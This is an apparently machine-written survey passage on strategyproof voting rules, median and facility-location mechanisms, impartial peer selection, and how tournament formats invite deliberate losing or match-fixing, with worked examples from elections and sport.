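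Averaging over beliefs helps so little because the requirement must hold for every distribution over rankings. When a voter swaps two neighbouring candidates, each remaining candidate's average chance of winning must stay the same. The change in this average is a polynomial in the probabilities of the rankings, with one term for each possible collection of other ballots. Since the polynomial is zero for every distribution, all its terms must be zero. Each remaining candidate's chance must therefore stay the same whatever the other ballots are, which is one of Gibbard's two conditions for full strategyproofness.

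### Rules for voters with coarse beliefs

The impossibility depends on voters having very precise beliefs. In *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) assume a large electorate in which voters think in round numbers, such as multiples of 1%.

Plurality still gives such voters a reason to lie. Suppose a voter ranks c, a, b and thinks each of 10,000 other voters is equally likely to support a or b. The other votes tie with probability about 0.8%. If ties are broken at random, voting for a instead of c raises a's chance of winning by about 0.4 percentage points.

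Leung and colleagues modify plurality to remove this incentive:

1. Count the first places and eliminate every candidate who is too far behind the leader. The permitted gap is somewhat larger than √n votes.
2. Transfer the ballots to the remaining candidates, recount, and repeat until nobody else is eliminated.
3. Elect the remaining candidate with the most first places.

In the example, c is almost certain to be eliminated, and the voter's honest ballot then counts for a. The voter no longer needs to lie to help a beat b.

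With a million voters and probabilities in multiples of 1%, two candidates' expected counts are either equal or at least 10,000 votes apart. The actual gap is typically within about 1,000 votes of its expected value. If the permitted gap is 5,000 votes, the voter is therefore nearly certain which candidates will survive each round and that one ballot will not change which ones do. The survivors of the last round have equal expected counts, so an honest ballot is best in the final plurality vote.

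A lie still has a tiny chance of affecting an elimination. To offset this, Leung and colleagues occasionally use the randomised Borda rule, a lottery in which every lie lowers the liar's expected utility. The probability of using it can fall exponentially as the electorate grows, provided voters' utilities are also coarse. Honesty is then exactly optimal, and a dominated candidate has only an exponentially small chance of winning. Except when the lottery is used, the winner's original number of first places is within the permitted gap of the highest.

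If honesty is best under each coarse belief, it is also best for a voter who is unsure which one is correct. But the assumption excludes many of the close races in which a vote matters most. For example, a voter who expects a gap of 5,000 votes between two candidates, or 0.5% of the electorate, may think one ballot could decide who is eliminated.

### When voters expect others to agree with them

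It is unrealistic to assume that votes in large elections are independent. Halpern, Li and Procaccia (2023), in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, point out that a voter may reasonably expect a candidate to get anywhere between 45% and 55% of the vote, but if votes were independent draws from a known distribution, the voter could predict the share almost exactly. Voters may also expect others to share their views, because the reasons that persuaded them could persuade other people.

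Halpern and colleagues prove that honesty is best under plurality for voters with beliefs of this kind. Suppose a voter's favourite is a, and two situations differ only in that a and b have swapped vote totals. The voter must think the situation in which a has more votes is at least as likely as the other. A vote for b could help b beat c in one situation, but a vote for a would help a beat c in the other, which is at least as likely and worth more to the voter. The result covers several standard models in which people's rankings are noisy versions of one correct ranking.

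Plurality is the only positional scoring rule with this guarantee across these models. With three candidates and enough voters, every other scoring rule gives some voters a reason to lie, and Borda does so with any number of voters. Copeland and maximin also fail in some examples. The incentive requirement therefore favours plurality, which can elect a candidate whom most voters rank last.

The guarantee also does not cover the voters most tempted to lie, such as supporters of a minor party who have seen the polls and do not expect their favourite to do better than the leaders.

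Majumdar and Sen (2021), in *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, show that an efficient deterministic rule must again be a dictatorship if it makes honesty optimal under every belief in a broad class of positively correlated beliefs.

A designer could also let voters act on their beliefs about each other. Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, show that such rules can improve on random dictatorship for everyone. In the earlier example, two voters have opposite rankings, but both like the compromise b almost as much as their favourites. The rule could let them agree on b, while either could still insist on the coin toss. With several possible compromises, however, a voter must guess which ones the other would accept.

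## Restricting the preferences voters may have

A rule can be fully strategyproof without being a dictatorship if voters never hold certain preferences, because it only has to prevent voters with the remaining preferences from gaining by misreporting them.

In the earlier majority cycle, the rankings are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, so each candidate is last on one ballot. If the candidates are arranged on a line with b in the middle, and no voter ranks b last, then the rankings a, c, b and c, a, b are excluded and the cycle cannot occur. The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also no longer applies, because it requires all six rankings to be possible.

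### The median voter

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied voters who agree on how the candidates are arranged on a line. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter has a favourite position, called the peak, and prefers the nearer of any two candidates on the same side of it. Candidates on opposite sides of the peak can come in either order. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, consider single-peakedness a natural assumption when a group votes on a number. It is also a strong assumption, because each voter must rank a candidate at one end of the line last, a candidate at one end of the remaining line next to last, and so on. With ten candidates, only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are single-peaked.

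Suppose five voters must choose a number from 0 to 100, and their peaks are 10, 20, 50, 60 and 90. The median peak, 50, is the Condorcet winner because the voters at 50, 60 and 90 prefer it to any lower number, and the voters at 10, 20 and 50 prefer it to any higher one. The same argument works for any odd number of voters. With an even number there may be two median peaks, and Grossi shows that neither loses a pairwise vote.

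Electing the median peak is also strategyproof. The voter at 10 can report any number up to 50 without changing the result, and a higher report can only move the median up, away from the voter's peak. Similarly, the voters at 60 and 90 can only move the median down, away from their peaks, and the voter at 50 already has the best result. No group of voters can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. To push the result above 50, at least one voter with a peak of 50 or less must report a number above 50, and that voter would be worse off.

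The mean of the five peaks is 46, but electing the mean is not strategyproof. The voter at 50 can move the result to 50 by reporting 70, and the voter at 90 can raise it to 48 by reporting 100. If voters keep adjusting until nobody can gain, the voters at 10 and 20 report 0, those at 60 and 90 report 100, and the voter at 50 reports 50. The result is then 50, but four of the five ballots are false.

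### Moulin's generalised medians

The median belongs to a family of strategyproof rules that *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) describes completely. Each rule in the family adds n − 1 fixed ballots to the n real ones and elects the median of all 2n − 1. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026) presents a version of the result in which a rule for single-peaked preferences is anonymous, ex post efficient and strategyproof if and only if it has this form. The fixed ballots can never overrule a unanimous electorate because there are fewer of them than voters.

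With five voters, we choose four fixed ballots:

| Fixed ballots | Winner for peaks 10, 20, 50, 60, 90 | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 50 | Elects the median peak |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | Elects the lowest peak |
| 0, 100, 100, 100 | 60 | Elects the second-highest peak |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | Keeps 40 unless all the peaks are on one side of it |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | Gives the result that strategic voters reach under the mean |

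Not all of these rules follow the majority, since the one that keeps 40 does so although three of the five voters prefer 50. Lederer (2025), in *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, notes that the plain median is the only generalised median that always elects any candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first.

Nakada and Yoshimura also give a reason to use the median that is unrelated to incentives. Suppose we know only the voters' peaks. We want a winner that no other candidate would beat in a pairwise vote, whatever the rest of the rankings, and a result that doesn't change when the most extreme peaks move. With an odd number of voters, the median is the only ex post efficient rule that meets both requirements.

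### Limits of the median

Voters may not see that honesty is safe under the median. Obvious strategyproofness, a stricter standard, requires the worst possible result of honesty to be at least as good as the best possible result of a lie. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that the median fails this test with three or more voters. A voter whose peak is 10 can get 90 by being honest if everyone else reports 90, and can get 10 by lying if everyone else reports 10. Electing the lowest peak passes if an official counts up from 0 until someone says stop, because each voter clearly does best by waiting for their own peak. But this rule lets one extreme voter decide. The only other unanimous rules that pass are electing the highest peak, dictatorship, and combinations of these.

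The median also depends on voters wanting the result close to their peak. Some residents may want a new facility nearby, while others want it as far as possible from a particular spot. If the designer knows which residents are of which type, strategyproof rules still exist, but *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) finds that residents who want the facility far away have little influence. Their preferences count only after the other residents have narrowed the choice to at most two neighbouring locations.

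When candidates differ in more than one dimension, there may be no Condorcet winner. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which no alternative can win a 64% majority against the mean voter's favourite. Taking the median of voters' favourites separately in each dimension is strategyproof if voters prefer points at a shorter straight-line distance from their favourite, but it can choose a point that everyone dislikes.

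For example, suppose three voters must set the budgets of three projects. Each wants to spend £1 million on a different project and nothing on the other two. The median budget for every project is zero, so the group spends nothing. This outcome is a distance of 1 from each voter's favourite budget. Spending a third of a million pounds on each project would reduce that distance to 0.82, so all three would be better off.

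### Total distance and largest distance

On a line, we can also judge a rule by how far its result is from the voters. *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) considers where to put a public facility such as a library, and measures how badly off each voter is by their distance from it.

On a line, placing the facility at the median voter's position is strategyproof and minimises the voters' total distance. In the five-voter example, the total distance is 120 from the median and 124 from the mean. With an odd number of voters, any move away from the median takes the facility further from a majority of voters and closer to at most a minority, so the total rises. For general distances, no strategyproof rule guarantees a ratio below 3 − 2/n. The result for the line also requires that the facility can go anywhere. With only two possible locations, no strategyproof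 rule can guarantee a ratio below 2, even on a line.

If the aim is instead to minimise the largest distance to any voter, the best location is midway between the two outermost peaks. In the example this is 50, the same as the median. But the voter at 10 could move the midpoint to 45 by reporting 0. The median is still strategyproof, but its largest distance can be twice the minimum. With four voters at 10 and one at 90, the largest distance is 80 from the median and 40 from the midpoint.

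No deterministic strategyproof rule can do better than this ratio of 2. Suppose one did, and two voters report 0 and 1. The rule must place the facility at some point y strictly between them, and by symmetry we can assume that y is at least 1/2. Now suppose the second voter is really at y. If this voter is honest, the rule must place the facility strictly between 0 and y to keep the ratio below 2. The voter therefore gains by reporting 1, which puts the facility exactly at y.

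A rule that uses chance can reduce the ratio to 3/2. It picks the leftmost and rightmost peaks with probability 1/4 each and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. In the five-voter example, the expected largest distance is 60, compared with a minimum of 40. If the voter at 10 reports 0, the midpoint moves 5 closer to the voter, which reduces the voter's expected distance by 2.5 because the rule picks the midpoint half the time. But the leftmost reported peak moves 10 away from the voter, which adds 2.5 to the expected distance, so the voter gains nothing by lying.

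This is the best possible ratio. Suppose two voters report 0 and 1. Their expected distances from the facility add up to at least 1, so one of them, say the voter at 1, has an expected distance of at least 1/2. If this voter reports 2 instead, strategyproofness requires the facility's expected distance from 1 to remain at least 1/2. When the voters really are at 0 and 2, the larger of their distances from the facility equals 1 plus the facility's distance from 1. Its expected value is therefore at least 3/2, while the minimum, reached by placing the facility at 1, is 1.

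We can define measures between total distance and largest distance by raising each distance to a power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) shows that the median has a ratio of 2^(1 − 1/p) under these measures, the best possible for a strategyproof rule that doesn't use randomness. The ratio is 1 for total distance (p = 1) and approaches 2 as p grows and the measure approaches the largest distance.

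| What the designer minimises | Best location | Best strategyproof ratio without chance | Best strategyproof ratio with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | Median | 1 | 1 |
| Root of the summed squares (p = 2) | Mean | 1.41 | At most 1.21 |
| Largest distance | Midpoint | 2 | 1.5 |

In the five-voter example, the median does only 1% worse than the mean on the middle measure, far better than its worst case.

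### Circles, networks and two facilities

These results depend on the shape of the space. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) reports that on a circle, the worst-case ratio for total distance grows in proportion to n under any deterministic strategyproof rule. Uniform random dictatorship guarantees a ratio of 2 − 2/n on any network. This is better than its 3 − 2/n in general spaces because the facility goes exactly where the randomly chosen voter is, instead of at the nearest candidate.

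*Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) points out that a dictatorship is as good as any other deterministic strategyproof rule when rules are judged by the largest distance between a voter and the facility. If the best location is within distance D of every voter, the dictator's own location is within 2D of every voter, which gives a ratio of 2. This measure counts only the worst-off voter, so it does not penalise a rule for ignoring everyone but the dictator.

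If the town builds two facilities and each voter uses the nearer one, voters can manipulate even a rule that minimises total distance. Suppose one voter is at −1, one is at 1 and many are at 0. The best plan puts one facility at 0 and the other at either −1 or 1. If the rule chooses −1, the voter at 1 can report 1.5 instead. Leaving this voter without a facility now appears to add more distance than leaving out the voter at −1, so the rule puts one at 1.5. The voter is then only 0.5 from a facility, instead of 1. According to Chan and colleagues, the best ratio for strategyproof rules that don't use chance is n − 2, achieved by building at the two outermost peaks. Strategyproof rules that use chance can achieve a ratio of 4.

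### Profiles with a Condorcet winner

An election may have a Condorcet winner even when the candidates don't fall along a natural line. Electing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof if every permitted profile has one and the number of voters is odd. If a false ballot changes the winner from x to y, it must have reversed the majority between them, so the voter must have moved y above x. The voter therefore prefers x to y and is worse off for lying.

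Campbell and Kelly proved that, with at least three candidates, the Condorcet rule is the only deterministic rule on profiles with a Condorcet winner that is strategyproof, lets every candidate win and is not a dictatorship. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch extended the result to lotteries in 2023. They showed that if each candidate wins with certainty in some profile, a strategyproof rule must be a mixture of the Condorcet rule and a random dictatorship. For an even number of voters, they get the same result by breaking pairwise ties with a fixed ranking and including the profiles that have a Condorcet winner after tie-breaking.

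The result is fragile because adding a single profile can leave random dictatorships as the only strategyproof rules. The table shows three profiles with a Condorcet winner. Each is one swap away from the profile a, b, c; b, c, a; c, a, b, which produces a majority cycle.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Condorcet winner | Ballot that creates the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | b, c, a | c, a, b | c | Voter 1 reports a, b, c |
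| a, b, c | b, a, c | c, a, b | a | Voter 2 reports b, c, a |
| a, b, c | b, c, a | c, b, a | b | Voter 3 reports c, a, b |

The earlier proof that no strategyproof lottery is Condorcet-consistent also applies to mixtures. Suppose a rule elects the Condorcet winner 60% of the time and otherwise uses uniform random dictatorship. The swap in the first row leaves a in place, the second leaves b, and the third leaves c, so each must keep its 13.3% chance in the cycle. These chances add up to 40%, but they must add up to 100%, which happens only if the rule always uses random dictatorship.

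In practice, voters can also submit false ballots that lead outside the permitted profiles, a case the theorem does not cover. Even if the voters' true preferences always produce a Condorcet winner, the rule must still choose a winner when the ballots form a cycle. If it elects a in the cycle, voter 1 in the first row gains by creating one. If it elects b, voter 2 in the second row gains, and if it elects c, voter 3 in the third row gains. If it draws lots, each of these voters gains on average whenever their second choice is worth less than half as much to them as their first, with their last choice worth zero.

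Single-peaked preferences on a known line avoid this problem because, as Elkind and colleagues explain, the line restricts each ballot separately. Any combination of permitted ballots is therefore a permitted profile. In the first row of the table, nobody ranks c last, so the preferences are single-peaked with c in the middle. If the designer knows this order in advance, the rule can reject voter 1's false ballot, which ranks c last. A median rule that uses only the voters' peaks would give the same result for either ballot, because voter 1's peak is the same in both. But if the designer knows only that the preferences fit some line, and has to infer which one from the ballots, voter 1 can still create a cycle.

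### When the voters are the candidates

When a group gives a prize to one of its own members, we can instead assume that each member cares only about winning. Suppose each member can nominate any number of others. A rule is impartial if a member's nominations never affect their own chance of winning. Under such a rule, members have no reason to withhold a nomination from a strong rival. We can measure the quality of the result by dividing the winner's expected number of nominations by the highest number anyone receives.

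*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) shows that impartial rules without chance can guarantee nothing by this measure. Suppose Ann and Bob nominate each other and there are no other nominations. A rule with a positive guarantee must elect one of them, say Ann. If Bob withdraws his nomination, impartiality requires that he still lose. The winner then has no nominations, because Bob has the only one.

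Choosing more winners does not help if their number is fixed. Suppose a rule must choose exactly two of three people, and leaves out Cat when nobody has any nominations. Ann and Bob can each either nominate Cat or not, which makes four cases with eight winning places in total. Cat should be chosen in the three cases where she alone has nominations, so Ann and Bob must fill the other five places. Ann's own nomination cannot affect whether she is chosen, so she fills an even number of places. The same is true of Bob, but two even numbers cannot add up to five. This argument no longer applies if the rule may also choose fewer than two people. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (2025) describes such a rule that uses no randomness and whose winners always have at least half as many nominations in total as the best pair.

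A randomized rule can give a positive guarantee with a single winner. Alon and colleagues toss a coin for each member to decide whether they are a voter or a candidate, and the candidate with the most nominations from voters wins. This is impartial because voters cannot win and candidates' nominations do not count. The most popular member is a candidate with probability 1/2, and in that case half of their nominations come from voters on average. The winner has at least as many nominations from voters, so on average the winner has at least 1/4 of the highest number of nominations.

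The rule does better when the most popular member has many nominations. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, prove that the guarantee rises to 3/8 with two nominations, about 44% with ten and 48% with 100. They also found a rule that guarantees 1/2 in every case:

1. Put the members in a random order. The first is the initial leader, with a score of zero.
2. For each later member, count the nominations from people earlier in the order, leaving out the current leader's.
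3. If this number is at least the leader's score, the member becomes the new leader. Their score now includes any nomination from the old leader.
4. The last leader wins.

The rule leaves out the current leader's nomination at first because a leader could otherwise keep the lead by withholding it. It counts only nominations from people who can no longer win. If Ann's nomination of Bob is the only one, Bob wins when he comes after Ann in the order, which happens half the time.

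No impartial rule can guarantee a winner whose expected number of nominations is more than 1/2 of the highest number any member receives. If Ann and Bob nominate only each other, at least one of them, say Ann, wins with probability 1/2 or less. If Ann then withdraws her nomination, her chance stays the same because the rule is impartial, but she is now the only one with any nominations. This limit comes from cases with very few nominations. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) gives a rule whose winner has an expected number of nominations close to the highest when the most popular member has many. If everyone must nominate at least one person, Fischer and Klimm's rule guarantees at least 7/12 of the highest number, and no impartial rule can guarantee more than 3/4.

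Impartial rules do not stop members from trading nominations. Alon and colleagues prove that a rule under which no coalition can benefit all its members by lying can hardly do better than drawing lots. Some real systems are not meant to be impartial. Fischer and Klimm describe a programme at the US National Science Foundation in which applicants review one another's proposals and improve their own chances if their reviews agree with those of others. This is meant to encourage careful reviewing.

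### What real ballots look like

Larger collections of ballots confirm that public elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) finds one in 536 of 538 American elections and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) finds that instant runoff almost always elects this candidate.

Condorcet winners are less common in other group decisions. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 online polls, of which only 74% have a Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) finds one in 86% of cases in a broad collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities. Another 8% have a candidate who ties at least one pairwise vote but loses none, so ties explain more than half of the exceptions. Among the city rankings, only 37% have a Condorcet winner,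 and 35% have no unbeaten candidate.

A profile can have a Condorcet winner even when the voters use every possible ranking, so having one does not show that preferences are single-peaked. There is much less evidence on how often real preferences fit a line. The 2021 Minneapolis ballots did not, since they contained a majority cycle. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) tests methods for finding the best-fitting line, using data such as French election surveys and votes of US Supreme Court justices. These methods look for a line that fits most voters, and a designer could apply them to earlier surveys to choose the line before an election.

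The median rule still works fairly well if most, but not all, voters have single-peaked preferences along the line. Voters with such preferences have no reason to lie, whatever the others prefer, so only the exceptions may gain by lying. But the median may no longer be the Condorcet winner. Suppose 40 of 100 voters favour a left-wing candidate, 20 a centrist and 40 a right-wing candidate. If all of them have single-peaked preferences, the centrist beats the left-wing candidate by 60 to 40. The centrist still wins this contest if fewer than ten of the right-wing voters prefer the left-wing candidate to the centrist. If 15 do, the centrist loses by 45 to 55, but the median rule still elects the centrist.

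A rule that elects the Condorcet winner and has a fallback for cycles can be manipulated, but mainly when the ballots are close to a cycle. In the Minneapolis cycle, Arab beat Gordon but lost to Worlobah by 19 votes. If the fallback had elected Gordon, ten voters who ranked Worlobah first, Arab second and Gordon third could have made Arab the Condorcet winner by moving her to the top of their ballots, though no single voter could have done so alone.

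## Contestants who lose on purpose, and the limits of rules that prevent it

In a sports competition, the contestants themselves can manipulate the result by losing on purpose. Sometimes one team gains by doing this alone, and sometimes two teams gain by agreeing on the result of their match.

### Losing to get an easier draw

At the 2012 London Olympics, women's doubles badminton began with groups of four pairs. The top two in each group advanced to a knockout stage, where their opponents depended on their group placing. The BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012) describes a match between a Chinese pair, Yu Yang and Wang Xiaoli, and a South Korean pair, Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na. Both pairs had already qualified. The winners would have to face another strong Chinese pair before the final, and if Yu and Wang lost, the two Chinese pairs could meet only in the final. Both sides made basic errors,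 and the longest rally of the first game lasted four shots. The South Koreans won in 23 minutes.

Another South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair then played much the same way, because the winners of their match would face Yu and Wang. Officials disqualified all four pairs for not trying to win. Yu said she and Wang had only been saving energy for the knockout stage. Some players blamed the format, which had replaced a straight knockout.

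A straight knockout is monotone because a team that loses is out. The Copeland rule is also monotone if it breaks ties in a fixed order, since a deliberate loss lowers a team's own score and raises a rival's. But monotonicity can fail when a competition combines groups with a knockout. Suppose the top two teams in each of two groups reach the semi-finals, where each group winner plays the other group's runner-up:

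- Team a can beat everyone except x, who has finished second in the other group behind y.
- If a wins its group, it meets x in the semi-final and goes out.
- If a loses on purpose to b and finishes second behind b, it meets y instead and wins. If b beats x in the other semi-final, a then beats b in the final and takes the title.

When the top two in a group both advance, the incentive to lose on purpose comes from the group stage, and no change to the later rounds can remove it, according to Schneider and colleagues' summary of a theorem in Pauly's *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?* (2014). The theorem assumes some reasonable side-conditions, and Pauly used a computer for part of the proof. The University of Groningen's *Losing at the World Cup could be an advantage* (2014) gives an example from that year's football World Cup. If Brazil had finished second in its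 group, Chile and the Netherlands would both have had a reason to lose in their own group to avoid meeting Brazil.

*Strategic manipulation in tournament games* (Vong, 2017) shows that letting only the group winners advance is necessary and sufficient to prevent deliberate losing, even when players don't mind exerting effort. But this rule eliminates three-quarters of the teams in groups of four, and a team can go out after one bad result. *Choose your opponent* proposes keeping the runners-up and letting the best group winners pick their opponents, instead of fixing the bracket in advance. A team that wants to avoid a strong opponent then has a reason to win its group.

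### Losing to change other clubs' places

Losing on purpose can also help a team whose place is already settled. In *Misaligned incentives in sports*, Csató and Ilyin (2025) found an example in the 2024/25 qualification rules for the Champions League, Europe's leading club football competition.

The top four clubs in the German league qualified directly that season. Germany also had an extra place because its clubs had done well in Europe the year before, and this went to its highest-placed club that had not already qualified. The previous season's Champions League winner also qualified automatically.

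Before the last round of the 2023/24 German season, Eintracht Frankfurt was sixth, and Borussia Dortmund had reached the Champions League final. Dortmund was four points behind fourth-placed RB Leipzig, so it could finish only fifth. Csató and Ilyin consider what would have happened if Dortmund had won an earlier match that it lost to Hoffenheim. Dortmund would then have been only one point behind Leipzig. Frankfurt would have been certain to finish sixth, because Hoffenheim would have had too few points to catch it. The German clubs that qualified would have depended on Dortmund's results:

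| Dortmund's place in the league | If Dortmund won the final | If Dortmund lost the final |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Top five | Top five |
| Fifth | Top six | Top five |

If Dortmund finished fourth and won the final, it would not need the winner's place, which would go to the Ukrainian champion. If Dortmund finished fifth and won, it would use the winner's place, and the extra German place would pass to Frankfurt. Frankfurt played Leipzig in its last match. Losing would not have harmed Frankfurt's own position and would have made sure that Leipzig stayed ahead of Dortmund.

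Csató and Ilyin compare two ways to fix this:

- The organisers could award the extra place before they fill any vacancy. This removes Frankfurt's incentive but leaves a rarer one. A club that is already out of the Champions League may want a particular opponent to win it, because that would create a vacancy for the club the next season. The Swiss champion, Young Boys, could have improved its chances in this way by losing to Celtic in 2024/25.
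- The organisers could give any vacancy to the next club in the winner's own league. This removes the incentive entirely, but it gives more places to countries that already have strong clubs.

Csató and Ilyin list similar flaws in the club competitions of UEFA, European football's governing body, in every season since 2009/10, although a general solution has been available since 2013. In a Dutch match in May 2012, Heerenveen would have been better off losing to Feyenoord than drawing.

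### A result that suits both teams

Two teams can also cooperate at the expense of a third. At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany and Austria played the last match in their group after Algeria had finished its matches. West Germany needed a win, and Austria would still advance if it lost by a small margin. West Germany scored early, and then both sides more or less stopped playing. The match ended 1–0, which sent both through and eliminated Algeria. Schneider and colleagues note that nobody formally investigated the match, although many fans were sure the teams had agreed on the result in advance.

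The last matches in each World Cup group now start at the same time so that teams know less about which results they need, but this does not always help. At the 2026 World Cup, some third-placed teams also advanced, so whether a team went through could depend on results in other groups. When Algeria and Austria met in the last round of their group, a draw would send both through and eliminate Iran, from another group. They drew 3–3. According to *Austria, Algeria both advance at World Cup with stunning 3-3 draw* (Skretta, 2026), Algeria seemed content to run out the clock at 2–2 but then scored in stoppage time, leaving Austria on the verge of elimination until it equalised moments later. Two teams that had agreed on a draw would probably not have taken that risk, but the format had given them a reason to agree on one.

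### Two standards for match-fixing

The theory of match-fixing mostly considers a simpler competition, a single round-robin for one title. Altman and Kleinberg distinguish two standards for such rules:

- A rule is Pareto non-manipulable for coalitions of up to k teams, or k-PNM, if no such coalition can fix matches among its members in a way that raises at least one member's chance of the title and lowers nobody's in the coalition.
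- A rule is strongly non-manipulable, or k-SNM, if no such coalition can raise its members' joint chance of the title.

The second standard is stricter because it also rules out deals that hurt one member of the pair. These deals matter when teams can share a prize. Suppose losing a match lowers one team's chance of winning £1 million by 10 percentage points but raises its opponent's chance by 30. On average, the first team loses £100,000 and the second gains £300,000, so both are better off if the second pays the first a £200,000 bribe. Two teams with the same owner or from the same country may not need a bribe.

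Under a 2-SNM rule, the chance that either of two teams wins the tournament must be the same whichever of them wins their match. If that chance were higher when team x beats team y, the two teams would gain by having y lose on purpose whenever y was going to win.

### Why an undefeated team cannot always win

No Condorcet-consistent rule for three or more teams is 2-SNM, even if it uses chance. The proof needs only a cycle of three teams. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and all three beat everyone else. Any two of them can make one of the pair undefeated:

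- If a loses to b on purpose, b is undefeated.
- If b loses to c on purpose, c is undefeated.
- If c loses to a on purpose, a is undefeated.

A Condorcet-consistent rule must give the title to an undefeated team, so each of these deals raises the pair's joint chance of winning to 1. Before any deal, the chances of a, b and c add up to at most 1, so at least one pair has a joint chance of 2/3 or less. That pair can gain at least 1/3 by making a deal.

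A rule that doesn't use chance can't meet even the weaker standard. Only one team in the cycle can win, so at least two of the three get nothing. If those two fix their match, one of them wins the title and the other is no worse off. Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved this version first, in *Nonmanipulable Selections from a Tournament* (2009). Schneider and colleagues point out that such cycles also occur at the highest levels of professional sport.

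### A rule without chance that pairs cannot manipulate

Altman and colleagues then asked for much less than Condorcet-consistency. They required only that every team win the title in at least one tournament. Their rule for four or more teams starts with three of them, a, b and c, and looks at a's matches against the other two:

| Match between a and b | Match between a and c | Champion |
|---|---|---|
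| a wins | a wins | a |
| b wins | a wins | b |
| a wins | c wins | c |
| b wins | c wins | One of the remaining teams |

If one team remains, it wins the title. If two remain, the match between them decides the winner. If more than two remain, the rule generally starts again with those teams.

The match between a and b shows why no pair can gain. If a beats c, this match decides whether a or b wins the title, so the title stays within the pair. If a loses to c, the match decides between c and the remaining teams, so neither a nor b can win. The same argument applies to the match between a and c. The rule is also monotone.

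With six teams, three remain after the first step (d, e and f), and the rule cannot start again with them because no suitable rule exists for exactly three teams. Altman and colleagues therefore use other matches to choose among them. If the match between b and c goes one way, d wins the title. If it goes the other way, the match between a and d decides whether e or f wins. In each case, the teams in the deciding match cannot benefit from its result.

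Counting the possible tournaments shows why three teams are an exception. If a pair can never gain, the match between b and c cannot affect whether a wins the title, so whether a wins depends only on a's own two matches. The same is true of b and c. If the same result in the match between a and b left both able to win the title, we could choose the other two results so that both won at once, which is impossible. So a can win the title only after one result of that match, and b only after the other. The same holds for every pair, so each team needs a particular result in each of its two matches and can win in only two of the eight possible tournaments. The three teams together can therefore win at most six, which leaves at least two tournaments with no champion.

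For four or more teams, Altman and colleagues' rule shows that honest play doesn't require randomness, but the rule can pick a terrible champion. With four teams, d wins the title if it loses every match and b and c both beat a, even though either b or c has then won every match. Other rules may do better. By working out which choices of champion force others, Altman and colleagues found 146 monotone rules for four teams that no pair can manipulate and under which every team can win.

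These rules also depend on teams caring only about winning the title for themselves or their partners. If a team might want to help any other team win, the only deterministic rules that give it no reason to lose on purpose choose the same champion whatever the results.

### Deals that must not hurt either team

A rule that uses chance can satisfy both the weaker standard and Condorcet-consistency. Altman and Kleinberg give several examples that use the top cycle, the smallest group of teams who all beat everyone outside it. The top-cycle rule picks the champion at random from this group, giving each team an equal chance. If one team is undefeated, it is the only team in the top cycle, so it always wins.

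No coalition can manipulate this rule without hurting one of its members. If no member is in the top cycle, fixing matches between members changes nothing. If at least one member is in the top cycle, the only way for the coalition to gain without hurting any member is to push an outsider out of it.

This cannot work. A team is in the top cycle exactly when a chain of wins leads from it to every other team. If an outsider z is in the top cycle, a chain of wins within the top cycle leads from z to a coalition member. If x is the first coalition member on this chain, no match on the chain between z and x is between two coalition members, so a deal cannot change it. If x stays in the top cycle, z must stay too, because a chain still leads from z through x to every other team. The coalition can therefore push z out only if x also drops out and loses its chance of the title.

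Altman and Kleinberg describe two other Condorcet-consistent rules that pairs cannot manipulate in this sense:

- The removal rule removes teams at random until one of those left beats all the others.
- The caterpillar rule puts the teams in a random order. The first two play, the winner plays the third, and so on.

Both usually distinguish more between strong and weak teams. The table shows the chances for four teams when none is undefeated and none loses every match, along with the chances under the random-pair rule.

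| Team | Beats | Top cycle | Removal | Caterpillar | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, d | 1/4 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| b | c, d | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| c | a | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| d | c | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

Pairs of teams cannot manipulate the removal and caterpillar rules, because a team in the top cycle always lowers its own chance of winning the tournament by losing a match to another team in the cycle. But three teams can. Under the caterpillar rule, if b loses to d and d loses to c, both on purpose, c's chance rises from 1/4 to 5/12, b's and d's stay the same, and a's falls.

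The weaker standard still allows very profitable deals. Suppose that in a ten-team tournament, team a loses only to team z, and z beats only a. All ten teams are in the top cycle, so each has a 10% chance of winning under the top-cycle rule. If z loses to a on purpose, a is certain to win. The rule meets the weaker standard only because z gives up its own 10% chance, and a small share of a's prize could make up for that.

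### What an undefeated team can be guaranteed

The random-pair rule meets the stronger standard for coalitions of every size. If both teams it draws are in the coalition, a coalition member wins the title either way. If at most one is, the coalition's members cannot change the result by making a deal among themselves. The rule is also monotone.

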